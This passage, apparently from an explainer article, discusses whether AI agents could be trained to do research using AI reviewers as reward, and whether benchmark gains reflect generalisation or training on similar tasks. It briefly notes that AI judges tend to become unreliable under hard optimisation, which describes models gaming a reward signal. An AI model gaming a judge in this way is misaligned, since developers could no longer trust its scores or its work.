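That could change if developers find a reward for research. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that research has a generator-verifier gap too, because the AI reviewers rejected bad papers that the agents could not improve. If those reviewers can also recognise good papers, and remain reliable under hard optimisation, as AI judges tend not to, developers could use them in training much as they use verifiers. The experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise good papers, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would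 have done equally well.

If models do improve at research, it will be difficult to say why. Burnham thinks that we have seen some real generalisation, but that it is unclear how much of the improvement came from developers adding similar tasks to the training. He says coding agents turned out to be useful for more than the benchmarks covered, perhaps because companies had trained them on many more tasks than outsiders could see. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores may also have come from training on similar tasks. GlyphBench alone offers more than 360 game tasks for training, and a company could easily build a larger private collection. A model trained on both mathematics and games would improve at both, even if training on one did not help with the other.

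Developers can also deliberately limit a model's abilities. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in frontier AI research, so a poor result from that model in this area would be weak evidence about whether mathematical skill transfers.

The controlled experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers chose the extra training. But they used small models and did not control those models' original training. The developer of a leading model would have to run the same comparison on it, with constructions as the extra training.
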